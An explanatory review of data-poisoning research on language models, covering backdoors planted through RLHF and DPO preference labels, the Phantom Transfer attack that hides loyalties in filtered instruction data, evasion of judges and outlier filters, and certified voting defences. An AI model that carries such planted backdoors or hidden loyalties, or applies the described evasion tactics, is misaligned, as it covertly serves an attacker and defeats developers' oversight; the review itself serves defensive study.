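Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a reward model, a network that reads a request and an answer and returns a score r. The answer that people chose should score higher than the one they rejected. The usual formula, named after Bradley and Terry, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

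If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A is two points ahead, it is about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the annotators' labels as probable as possible.

The chatbot then answers many requests, and the reward model scores the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot. In a simpler method, best-of-N, the chatbot writes N answers to each request and is trained on the highest-scoring one. Annotators don't label the new answers in either method, so their labels affect this stage only through the reward model.

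Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and computes the score from the chatbot's own probabilities:

r(answer) = β × log(probability under the new chatbot / probability under the original one)

DPO puts this score into the same formula, so raising the score of a chosen answer means making the chatbot more likely to write it. The constant β controls how close the new chatbot stays to the original. DPO is simpler and more stable than PPO, but every label now trains the chatbot directly.

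### Sabotage and honest disagreement

Honest annotators often disagree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that judgments vary with culture, expertise and fatigue, and that one user may like a detailed answer that another finds too long. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that, because of these honest differences, a developer has no correct label to check annotators' work against.

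In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) trained a reward model on unpoisoned comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. It agreed with the human label on 73% of new pairs, which they call very strong performance for such data. If a developer used that model to look for suspicious labels, more than a quarter of the honest ones would look wrong.

Searching for harmful text doesn't separate the two groups either, because honest annotators write harmful requests on purpose to teach the chatbot to refuse them.

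### The reward model breaks before the chatbot does

Rando and Tramèr's attacker is an annotator who writes requests and labels the answers, as the annotators of Anthropic's dataset did. The attacker wants a backdoor that makes the chatbot comply with any harmful request containing the trigger. Rando and Tramèr corrupted part of a set of about 42,500 pairs and trained models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table gives the results for the smaller size.

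| Poisoned share | Poisoned pairs | Reward model accuracy, no trigger | Reward model accuracy, with trigger | Backdoor in the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | no |
| 1% | 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% | no |
| 4% | 1,701 | 74.0% | 30.4% | no |
| 5% | 2,127 | 74.4% | 28.2% | yes |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% | yes, stronger |

Poisoning just 212 pairs, or 0.5% of the data, cut the reward model's accuracy to 42.5% when the trigger was present, without lowering it when the trigger was absent. Attacking the chatbot took ten times as much poisoned data, or 5%, though 3% was enough when the researchers ran the reinforcement learning twice over the data or when the attack covered only one harmful topic.

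The reward model only has to rank two existing answers, but the chatbot has to produce a harmful answer during training before the reward model can reward it, and the attacker can neither write nor label that answer. *RLHFPoison* (2023) gives a similar reason for its own attack's limited strength. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that RLHF's tolerance of honest labelling errors protects it against sabotage. They think poisoning 5% of the data might be impractical for a real attacker, although they assume that nobody checks the labels and that both stages of training use the same requests.

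A chatbot trained without a separate reward model can also learn a preference without fully acting on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the pairs in a DPO dataset to make two models speak negatively about AI whenever the subject came up. The attack worked to some extent on both, but the preference they learned carried over only partly to the answers they wrote.

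### Favourable mentions without a trigger

*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studied an attacker who adds pairs to a public dataset so that a chatbot will praise or criticise a chosen company or group. Unlike an annotator who only ranks a model's answers, this attacker also supplies the answers. The researchers added 2,000 pairs to 44,000 from Anthropic's dataset, and 3,500 to 349,000 comparisons derived from Reddit votes. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model with best-of-N.

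The experiments covered six targets, each with praise and with criticism, on both datasets. In 18 of the 24 cases, the share of answers with the intended mention rose during training and reached at least 10% after three rounds. In ten of the twelve cases involving praise, it reached 95% or more. Criticism was harder to instil, and in five cases the share stayed at 3% or below.

The poison made up only 1% of the Reddit pairs, compared with 5% in Rando and Tramèr's experiment. But the developer in this experiment also used the attacker's answers for the fine-tuning that comes before RLHF, where they made up 5.1% of the data.

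Baumgärtner and colleagues judged that detecting the poison would be ineffective because the attacker's answers closely resembled the originals in meaning and wording. They measured this resemblance but didn't run a detector on the poisoned pairs. A chatbot that brings up the same company in 95% of its answers would also be easy to catch after training.

They suggest getting the fine-tuning data and the reward model's data from different sources. To estimate the benefit, they had a clean reward model choose among the poisoned chatbot's answers. Early in training, it chose few answers containing the attacker's mentions, but it chose them once most of the available answers contained one.

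### How much poison DPO needs

*Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) repeated the backdoor attack with DPO on three models of about 7 billion parameters. When the poisoned pairs were chosen at random, they had to make up 4% to 5% of the data, much as with PPO. When they were carefully selected, 0.5% could be enough. After one model had trained for five passes over the data, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of its answers at 3.42 out of 5 with 0.5% selected poison and 3.43 with 4% random poison. After two passes, however, the rating was 2.09 with selected pairs, barely higher than the 1.99 with the same number of random ones.

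The 0.5% figure also assumes an attacker with broad access. To select the pairs, the attacker needed a model trained on the clean data and the ability to corrupt any pair in the dataset, while a hired annotator sees only the pairs they are given. The best pairs to corrupt for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for the other two models. Without a trigger, the attack required poisoning about 25% of the data, even with selected pairs.

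DPO models also differ greatly in how easily they pick up a backdoor. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 of them by poisoning 3% of the preference data so that a trigger would make the model mention a brand or political subject. Averaged over four such targets, the rate of mentions rose by less than 1 percentage point in one model and by 82 in another. Larger models were not consistently safer. In a separate attack that poisoned 5% of the data, the trigger lowered helpfulness scores by 21 to 58 points but honesty scores by at most 12.

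Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model's behaviour substantially. One of the curves they fitted, for an 8-billion-parameter model and one brand, suggests something less alarming:

log(rate of mentions) = 143.37 × (share of poison) − 7.41

On this curve, mentions roughly quadruple with each additional percentage point of poison. But 0.1% poison would raise them by only 15%, from a starting rate of about 6 in 10,000 answers.

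Methods built for honest mistakes offered little protection. One variant of DPO, designed to tolerate flipped labels, reduced the average damage in a similar test only from 30.0 to 28.6. An attacker's labels all push the same way, so they don't partly cancel out as random mistakes do. *CleanRM* (2026) uses a few trusted labels to correct noisy ones, but it too addresses noise, not sabotage. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) assumes an attacker who can flip a limited number of labels, and is closer to the work on certificates.

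### Votes from ordinary users

Chatbot companies also train their models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. A user can write requests and vote on the chatbot's answers, but can't submit answers for training. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that this limited access can be enough to plant false information. Their attacker writes a request that sometimes gets the chatbot to produce a false statement, and upvotes the answer when it does.

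Most of the tests used a 7-billion-parameter model and a training method that learns from single votes. With 200 poisoned examples among 2,000, the model chose a false description of an invented animal in 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. In a test with false financial news, adding 100 poisoned examples to 10,000 clean ones raised the share of times the model chose the false headline from 34% to 73%.

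The model was much less likely to repeat the falsehoods in its own words. When the researchers asked open questions about the animal or the news, up to 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 had no effect, and 5,000 among 10,000 produced the false claim in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was easier to teach and appeared in 60% of programs after 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the model could already write such code, and training only had to make it more likely to do so.

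The figures with DPO were far lower, at 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open questions, although the paper describes them as comparable. The paper tested no defence. A company that looked at votes by account would presumably notice one user voting hundreds of times on the same unusual claim.

### What an informed annotator would have to give up

Developers can check annotators by having several people compare the same pair of answers, or by mixing in questions with known answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) lists both among the established methods. An annotator who expects such checks has to label the clear cases honestly and cheat only where people are likely to disagree. They therefore can't reward blatantly harmful answers, but they can still slightly favor some company.

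Suppose 5% of annotators are malicious, three people label each pair, and the majority decides. If the honest annotators always agreed, the attackers would control only about 0.7% of pairs. If each honest annotator picks the better answer only 75% of the time, a single attacker also decides the pair whenever the other two disagree, which raises the attackers' share to nearly 6%. None of the experiments above measured how much harm an attacker could do by controlling pairs on which honest annotators disagree. Anthropic's dataset doesn't allow a majority vote, because only one person labelled each pair.

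Removing unreliable annotators also changes the results from honest data. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that excluding highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority judgment on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A saboteur with a fixed aim may be perfectly consistent and so pass this filter.

Another approach is to flag pairs whose labels a model predicts poorly. Pathmanathan and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs that their model fitted worst, and missed most of the poison. Removing the 10% it fitted best caught about 60% of the selected poison but did poorly on random poison. An attacker can therefore evade this second filter by poisoning random pairs, but must then poison 4% to 5% of the data instead of 0.5%. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring how much more data an attacker must poison to evade a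 filter. The filter would probably not have stopped the selected attack either, because 5% of the training data was poisoned and about 2% would have remained, which is more than the 0.5% that attack needs. Spectral and gradient-based filters did not separate the poison from clean data.

Fu and colleagues had more success with a filter that kept only the 10% of pairs with the best scores for following instructions. It cut the damage to one model's helpfulness from 48 points to 8. But the developer loses 90% of the data, and the attacker had not adapted to the filter. An attack that teaches unhelpfulness needs unhelpful answers, so making them good enough to pass the filter would probably weaken the attack. An attacker promoting a brand might be able to pass with little loss of effect. In the same researchers' brand data, a reward model gave the poisoned answers for one company an average score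 of 60.4, slightly above the 59.1 for the originals.

People can review the pairs that a model flags. If a clean reward model disagreed with 27% of the honest labels in Anthropic's set and with all of the 5% that were poisoned, it would flag about 13,000 pairs, one in six of them poisoned. Reviewing them at a minute each would take around 220 hours, which is feasible for a company. A reviewer who reads one annotator's pairs together could also notice a recurring phrase or brand that looks innocent in any single pair. A malicious annotator can't easily avoid this repetition, because the model learns the backdoor from it. None of the attack experiments included such a review.

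Limiting how many pairs each person can contribute forces an attacker to recruit accomplices or open more accounts. With a limit of 100 pairs, the 2,127 pairs in Rando and Tramèr's attack would take 22 annotators, and the 212 selected pairs in the DPO attack would take three. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) recommends limits for public chatbot rankings for the same reason, and also recommends looking for voters whose choices deviate from everyone else's. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead estimates each annotator's preferences separately and takes the median, so one extreme annotator has little influence. This method needs a fair number of labels from each person.

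Rando and Tramèr mention a simpler change, which is to have one person write the request and another rank the answers. If the developer pairs people at random, attackers who make up 5% of both groups would control both steps in only 0.25% of pairs. To control both steps in 5% of pairs, they would have to make up about 22% of each group. An attacker who can't put a trigger into the requests may have to use an attack without one, which required poisoning about 25% of the data in Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiments. The protection is incomplete because a trigger can also be an ordinary topic that already appears in honest people's requests.

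### Knowing who supplied a label

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in their largest model with 250 documents, or 0.00016% of its pretraining tokens. The attacks on preference data used a much larger share of the dataset, 0.5% to 5%, but the number of poisoned items was closer, at 212 to 2,127 pairs. It is unclear whether the share or the number matters more for larger preference datasets. Based on their results, Rando and Tramèr thought the share mattered more than the number of poisoned examples the model saw, while Hillel and colleagues found the opposite in their multiple-choice tests. For a company with a million pairs, the 5% attack could take 50,000 poisoned pairs if the share matters, or about 2,000 if the number does.

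A clearer advantage of preference data is its record of who contributed what. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) used 16,038 comparisons from 6,120 people, an average of fewer than three each. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which describes the public site where those people voted, reports a similar average across 240,000 votes. Supplying 5% of the smaller set would take about 800 comparisons, either from one person submitting roughly 300 times the average or from about 300 people submitting the average number. If a developer catches a malicious annotator, it can remove all of that person's labels, including those no filter flagged, and repeat the preference training, which takes far less compute than pretraining.

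This works best with annotators whose identities the developer has checked. Anyone can open several accounts on a chatbot site and vote from all of them. Many developers also download public preference datasets to save money, and Fu and colleagues note that they usually lack a full record of how the data was produced.

Careful records of preference data also don't protect the instruction data that a chatbot is trained on earlier. When Fu and colleagues moved their brand attack to the instruction data, its average success on one small model rose from 3.6% to 86.4%.

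## The Phantom Transfer experiment

The poisoned answers in Fu and colleagues' data named the brand they promoted, so a developer who suspected that brand could have searched for it. Draganov and colleagues tried to write poisoned instruction data with nothing in it to search for. They then gave the filters a description of how they had made the poison and what it favoured, to test whether the filters could then remove it.

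### Traits that pass through unrelated text

The attack builds on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. A language model can acquire a trait by training on text from another model that has the trait, even when the text seems unrelated to the trait. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) explains the basic experiment. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard replies that contain anything except numbers. Then they fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists without showing it the instruction. The student often starts naming owls as its favourite animal. Clarke and colleagues used the same effect to teach a model to answer in German by training it on lists of numbers.

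*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* points out that transfer happens even when the student sees only the tokens the teacher picked. Some transfer would be unsurprising if the student saw the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token.

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model. In a toy version, they took a small network with the same starting weights as the teacher and trained it to copy some of the teacher's outputs on images of random noise. It learned to recognise handwritten digits without seeing any.

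Using different base models for the teacher and student greatly weakens the effect but doesn't always eliminate it. Feng and colleagues told a Qwen model to love cats, had it write one million lists of numbers, and trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the lists. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings, while the Llama student did so in only a few percent.

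This seemed to make subliminal learning a poor method of attack. The attacker would have to know which model the developer would train and supply a lot of text for it. Demonstrations usually use tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026).

### Short answers with a hidden preference

Draganov and colleagues replaced the numbers with answers to ordinary requests. They took the requests from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset with 52,000 examples, and used Gemma-3 and GPT-4.1 as teachers. Each teacher had to answer as briefly as possible while favouring one of four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The researchers wanted to know whether an attacker could plant a secret loyalty, which makes a model covertly serve someone's interests.

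The researchers then used a list of roughly 100 word patterns for each target to remove direct and indirect references to it. GPT-5.1-mini, which had a description of the attack, checked every remaining answer three times, and the researchers discarded an answer if any check found even the slightest favourable sentiment. Most of the remaining answers looked like terse, ordinary replies about facts, grammar or code. For comparison, the teachers also wrote a clean set of short answers without favouring anything.

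The students were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3 and OLMo-2, from three model families. After training each student, the researchers asked it 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, president, leader or country. Across 32 combinations of teacher, student and target, students named the target 51% of the time on average, compared with 0.25% after training on the clean answers. GPT-4.1 named Reagan 84% of the time after training on Gemma-3's text, so the attack did not need a shared base model.

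The attack did not always work. Pro-Stalin data generated by GPT-4.1 raised mentions of Stalin to at most 2% in any student model, perhaps because GPT-4.1 would not adopt the role.

### What the filters caught

Before testing the filters on this data, Draganov and colleagues checked that they worked on other attacks. One filter looked for words unusually frequent compared with a reference dataset, and the other was a language-model judge. Without any information about the attack, both caught every poisoned example in a published backdoor dataset that used a rare trigger word. The word filter flagged no clean examples, and the judge flagged 6%.

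With full information, the judge also caught all the poison in two datasets that change a model's behaviour through seemingly harmless facts. The word filter caught all the poison in one of these datasets and none in the other. In another test, GPT-5 was the judge for two attacks that hide information in innocent-looking replies. Given the code the attacker used, it caught all 1,035 poisoned examples of each attack and flagged none of the 1,035 clean ones.

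The same two kinds of filter caught very little of the Phantom Transfer data that Gemma-3 had written:

| Filter | Lowest catch rate for any target | Highest catch rate for any target |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequency, basic | 4.1% | 5.1% |
| Word frequency, oracle | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Language-model judge, basic | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Language-model judge, oracle | 1.4% | 5.8% |

Removing 6% of the data at random would have worked as well. The basic judge flagged 7.8% of the clean short answers, a larger share than in any of the poisoned sets. The word filter mostly reacted to irrelevant features such as code formatting.

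The judge's low catch rate is less surprising given how the researchers made the data. They had already given GPT-5.1-mini a description of the attack and used it to discard everything it recognised as favourable. The oracle judge was the same model with similar instructions. The researchers were therefore like an attacker who runs a copy of the filter and publishes only what passes, so the low rate doesn't show how well a different judge would do.

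Feng and colleagues tried a different one. They listed words that suggest Catholicism without naming it and found that about one in 200 examples in the pro-Catholic data contained such a word. Gemini 3.5 Flash, using the original judging instructions, rejected about half of the sampled examples with a listed word and 2% of the others. The researchers then generated new data and filtered it with Gemini. A small Gemma student trained on this data named Catholicism at most about half as often as before, depending on the training method.

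That comparison comes from a single training run, but it suggests that the first judge missed text that contributed to the attack. It also shows that the attack can still partly work against a better judge, and an attacker could use Gemini too.

### What remained after each defence

Draganov and colleagues then trained new students on the defended data. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named each target after training on Gemma-3's answers. In the paraphrasing defense, GPT-5.1-mini rewrote every answer. The clustering, spectral and SPECTRE filters looked for outliers among numerical representations of the examples.

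| Defence | Reagan | UK | Catholicism | Stalin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 46% | 66% | 65% |
| Random removal of 10% | 78% | 36% | 66% | 59% |
| Oracle judge | 68% | 32% | 46% | 55% |
| Paraphrasing | 24% | 52% | 32% | 22% |
| Activation clustering | 64% | 30% | 56% | 49% |
| Spectral signatures | 78% | 36% | 72% | 65% |
| SPECTRE | 82% | 36% | 56% | 57% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 56% | 36% | 34% | 0% |

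The outlier filters did little better than random removal. Each figure comes from one training run and 50 questions, so small differences are not meaningful. Two equally biased models could easily differ by ten points.

Draganov and colleagues write that even the strongest defences produced only "marginal reductions". That is fair for the oracle judge, which lowered the average mention rate across all four students and four targets from 56% with random removal to 48%. Paraphrasing lowered it to 36%, and in GPT-4.1 Mini it cut mentions of Reagan from 78% to 24%. A developer would care about that drop, although 24% is still far above the rate for a clean model. Paraphrasing is also unpredictable, since mentions of the UK rose from 36% to 52% in the same student.

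The classifier's results contradict the stronger claim in the paper's abstract, that even a defender who knows precisely how the attacker placed the poison "cannot filter it out". The researchers trained it on clean answers and all four kinds of poison. It assigned 40% of new examples to the correct one of these five classes, twice the rate of guessing. After it removed every example it did not label clean, the attack for Stalin failed completely.

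The attack probably failed on the Stalin set because the classifier was best at recognising pro-Stalin answers and so removed more of the examples that made the attack work. A shortage of training data does not explain the failure, since the Stalin set still had 9,346 examples. That is more than twice the 4,266 left in the UK set, where the attack succeeded 36% of the time.

The classifier shows that some of this poison can be filtered out, but it is not a practical method for developers, because a real defender would not have thousands of labelled examples of the poison they were looking for.

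### Limits of the demonstration

The attack also looks less general than its best results suggest, and an attacker could not count on it working for an arbitrary target. Draganov and colleagues made 30 further datasets, each favouring a different public figure, and trained Gemma-3 students of three sizes on them. Mentions of the target rose by at least ten percentage points for 6 of the 30 figures in each of the two smaller students and for 11 in the largest. For several figures, including Picasso and Orwell, mentions did not rise at all. The test asked each student to name one favourite person, so it could have missed a weaker preference.

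The experiments also covered only training for short answers. Training cut the average length of GPT-4.1's replies to a set of test prompts from 273 characters to about 33, which few developers of a general chatbot would want. Longer answers would give the teacher more room to express a preference, but would also give a judge more evidence of it.

Some of the poisoned data also made the student model much worse, which could have raised suspicion. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, after training on Gemma-3's clean short answers, but between 23% and 36% after training on its poisoned ones. A developer who compared several datasets of short answers might reject the poisoned one for this reason, without noticing any preference. GPT-4.1's poisoned answers did less damage. The same student scored 56% to 63% after training on them, compared with 70%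 after training on GPT-4.1's clean answers.

The attack's success also depends on how the developer trains the model. Many developers save computing power with low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights trained in place of the whole model. Draganov and colleagues used adapters for their open models. When Feng and colleagues trained a smaller Gemma model on the pro-Catholic data, it named Catholicism in 53% of answers with a small adapter and 14% with full fine-tuning. A trial run with one training method can therefore make a dataset look safer than it would be with another.

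### Why the percentage matters

Every example in Draganov and colleagues' main datasets was poisoned, as could happen if a developer trained only on a downloaded synthetic dataset. To see what happens when a developer mixes sources, they also trained Gemma-3 on mixtures of pro-Catholic and clean answers. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 among 10,000, so doubling the number of poisoned examples while keeping their share at 40% did not make the attack more effective.

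Souly and colleagues found the reverse in pretraining, where 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor regardless of the amount of clean text in the training data. The results probably differ because that backdoor relied on a rare trigger, so clean text could not weaken it. The main Phantom Transfer attack has no trigger, so clean answers can counteract it by teaching the model to respond without the preference.

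*PoisonForge* (2026) supports this explanation with attacks that affect only certain tasks. Ten poisoned examples, or 1% of the instruction data, made models mention the attacker's chosen entity in an average of 38.8% of answers on the targeted tasks and less than 0.5% on other tasks. Most clean examples concerned those other tasks, so they did little to counteract the poison.

Draganov and colleagues also made a backdoored version of Phantom Transfer, in which the model favours one target mainly when the request mentions another. The backdoor worked in all four student models and survived both the oracle judge and paraphrasing. However, half of the 50,000 training examples were poisoned, so the result doesn't show that a trigger would let an attacker succeed by poisoning only a tiny share of the data.

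The attack's strength also depends on the kind of request. The student named Catholicism more than half the time when trained with 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended requests, such as requests for a story, but less than 20% of the time with the same number of answers to moderately open-ended requests. Replacing clean examples with poisoned answers to narrow factual questions also made the attack stronger, so even those answers carried some of the preference.

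Mixing in trusted data is therefore a defence that doesn't require the developer to find the poison. A poisoned set of 52,000 examples would make up about 5% of a collection of a million, far less than the 40% in the mixing experiment. But the developer would need a lot of data from sources they had good reason to trust, and the attack might still have a weak effect.

### Competing explanations

Researchers disagree about how the preference gets from the teacher to the student. The mechanism matters for filtering because it determines whether the poison is in individual examples or only in the dataset as a whole.

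Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar associations from the text they all train on. Admirers of a country or a religion tend to choose certain words and emphases, and a model that learns those habits may also pick up the admiration. This would explain why the attack works across model families, survives paraphrasing and is stronger when the teacher has more freedom in what to write. Feng and colleagues' test with Gemini supports this explanation. So does follow-up work they cite, in which people and language models could often identify the preference by reading the data. If it is right, better judges should catch more of the poison.

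Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation, using existing preference data instead of writing new text. They score each pair of answers by how much an instruction such as "love owls" would raise a model's preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one. A student trained on the highest-scoring pairs acquires the trait, although nobody wrote those answers to promote it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that this effect also transfers to different student models.

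The explanation relies on log-linearity, the idea that an instruction shifts the logarithms of a model's probabilities in a roughly linear way, so that many small shifts add up. Suppose that an instruction makes each of 1,000 answers 1% more likely. A single answer is almost no evidence that the teacher had the instruction. For all 1,000 together, the ratio is

1.01^1000 ≈ 21,000

The whole set is about 21,000 times more likely with the instruction than without it. Training combines all these small shifts, but a filter that judges one answer at a time can use only the 1% shift in that answer.

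A defender can also test the dataset as a whole. Suppose a weak classifier flags 30% of clean answers and 40% of poisoned ones. It would be too inaccurate to filter individual answers, but in a batch of 10,000 it would flag about 3,000 if the batch were clean and 4,000 if it were poisoned, and chance would rarely shift either count by more than 150. The developer could then reject everything from the supplier of a poisoned batch. This requires knowing roughly what to look for or having a way to find out. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* presents one such method, which recovered prompts that reflected the hidden trait from preference data chosen in this way.

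Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a third explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a set of values added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in some direction. They found that an instruction to love an animal acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that training on the teacher's lists of numbers gives the student a similar vector. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the lists eliminated nearly all of the transfer. Different models represent the same concept with different vectors, which would explain why lists of numbers rarely carry a trait from one model to another.

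This explanation has strong experimental support for number lists but fits Phantom Transfer less well. Draganov and colleagues generated answers using a steering vector in place of the instruction and left them unfiltered. The answers openly favoured the target, yet in most settings students trained on them named the target or something closely related less than 20% of the time. The researchers found it confusing that this text had less effect than their carefully filtered text. The test does not rule out steering vectors, since neither student was the model that had supplied the vector.

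Shared associations are currently the best-supported explanation for Phantom Transfer. This explanation is also compatible with log-linearity, because associations common to different models could make the small shifts point the same way in each.

### Filtering by loss

Draganov and colleagues did not test filters that remove the examples with the highest training loss. Wan and colleagues had proposed such a filter for instruction data. They expected a model to learn poisoned examples much more slowly than ordinary tasks, so the poisoned examples would still have a high loss partway through training and the developer could remove them.

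In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) tested loss-based filtering against an attack that teaches a model to refuse ordinary requests about a chosen group or topic. Such an attack could make a medical chatbot useless to patients of one ethnicity. Of the 10,000 training examples, 100 were poisoned. Removing the half with the highest loss eliminated 48 of them, about as many as removing half at random would. The share of poisoned examples therefore rose slightly, from 1% to 1.04%.

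The researchers think the filter failed because the model had already learned to refuse harmful requests. Refusing a new topic was easy to learn, so the poisoned examples did not have an unusually high loss. Pathmanathan and colleagues found something similar with preference data, where the examples their model fitted worst included little of the poisoned data. A loss filter flags examples that the model fits poorly, so an attacker who knows this can choose a behaviour that the model learns easily.

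Catching half of the poison would not have stopped the attack. When Al Mamun and colleagues limited the refusals to requests about one political party's healthcare policy, poisoning 0.2% of the data made a model refuse 73% of those requests.

### Checking the model after training

Draganov and colleagues conclude that developers can't rely on filters to stop sophisticated poisoning. They recommend recording where data comes from, examining whole datasets and auditing the model after training, preferably with access to its internal activity. Even if an attacker spreads a preference thinly across the data, the model must eventually express it, as with the insecure code that CodeScan looks for. In their own audits, which used direct questions, a GPT-5 judge flagged the model as suspicious in every test of the ordinary attack, compared with 30% for a clean model. Direct questions were much less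 effective on backdoored models, and the automated auditing tool Petri barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones.

Tools that inspect a model's internals can also miss unfamiliar poisoning attacks. Al Mamun and colleagues tested a detector that looks for unusual activity inside a model while it answers. Its accuracy was at least 98% on two known kinds of attack but only 5% to 13% on their refusal attack, even though the detector's training data included refusals about a different topic. Another detector, which examines an adapter's weights, classified all ten of their poisoned adapters as clean.

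## What can be proved about poisoned training data

The filters and audits described so far try to recognise poison, and an attacker who knows what they look for can often evade them. A developer can also assume that some poison will get through, and train the model so that a small number of poisoned examples cannot change its answers. Researchers have proved guarantees for this approach that hold whatever the poison looks like. They have also proved limits on detection, but the strongest of these concern a dishonest company that trains the model, and do not directly apply to poisoned data.

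### One vote for each part of the data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits a training set into parts, trains a separate classifier on each part and has the classifiers vote on each new input. Adding or removing one example changes only one part, so it can change only one classifier's vote.

This works only if a poisoned example cannot affect parts other than its own. If the developer assigned examples to parts in rotation, adding one at the front would move every other example to a different part. Levine and Feizi instead assign each example by a hash, a number computed from its contents. They also sort the examples within each part and fix the random seed, so each classifier depends only on the examples in its part.

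Each classifier that poison switches from the winning answer to the runner-up shrinks the lead by two votes, because the winner loses a vote and the runner-up gains one. An attacker with k poisoned examples can switch at most k classifiers, so a lead of at least 2k + 1 votes leaves the winner at least one vote ahead.

Suppose that 70 of 100 classifiers vote for one answer, 25 for another, and five for other answers. The certificate covers 22 added or removed examples, because even if each one moves a vote from the winner to the runner-up, the winner still leads by 48 votes to 47. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, since the attacker removes the original from one part of the training data and may add the new version to another. The certificate therefore covers only 11 altered examples.

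The developer can calculate this without clean data. The 100 classifiers may already have learned from poisoned examples, but if no more than 22 were added, training without them would have produced the same answer. The proof also holds if the attacker knows the data, the hash and the training procedure. It assumes the worst case, in which every poisoned example lands in a different part and completely controls that part's classifier.

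This certificate applies to a single answer, whereas the 2017 bound for outlier filters limits the average error. The certificate guarantees that the poison did not change the answer, but the answer may still be wrong.

According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the vote also protects against backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect on classifiers trained without poison. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't test it in advance, but can calculate the lead for each input as it arrives and treat a narrow lead as a warning.

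### How accuracy falls as the parts get smaller

To guarantee the result of a vote against 250 poisoned documents, the number that planted a backdoor in the pretraining experiments, the winner would need a lead of 2 × 250 + 1 = 501 votes. The developer would need at least 501 models, each trained on about 1/501 of the data, even if all of them agreed. If only 80% voted for the winner and 10% for the runner-up, the developer would need 716 models. If a corpus of 11 trillion tokens were split 501 ways, each model would learn from about 22 billion tokens, less than a quarter of what Zhang and colleagues used for their smallest model.

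Levine and Feizi measured the effect of splitting on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. The last column gives the largest number of training examples an attacker could add or remove with at least half the test images still correctly classified and certified.

| Training set | Parts | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified |
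|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (60,000) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits (60,000) | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs (50,000) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs (50,000) | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs (50,000) | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs (39,209) | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs (39,209) | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

A classifier trained on only 20 images of digits is right about half the time, and 3,000 such classifiers voting together are right 93% of the time. Photographs are much harder to classify. Splitting them into more parts adds votes, but it makes each classifier so inaccurate that the winning label's lead shrinks. The best certificate for photographs covers nine changes among 50,000 examples, or 0.018%.

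*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) presents a refinement called Finite Aggregation, which uses each example to train several classifiers and gets larger certificates from the same data.

### The most that any defence could tolerate

Perhaps no defence can do much better. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if even the best learning method needs n clean examples to get a task right, a defence with N training examples can tolerate at most about N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. If an attacker poisons that many, a random sample of n examples will contain about one poisoned example on average, so the learner can rarely get enough clean data.

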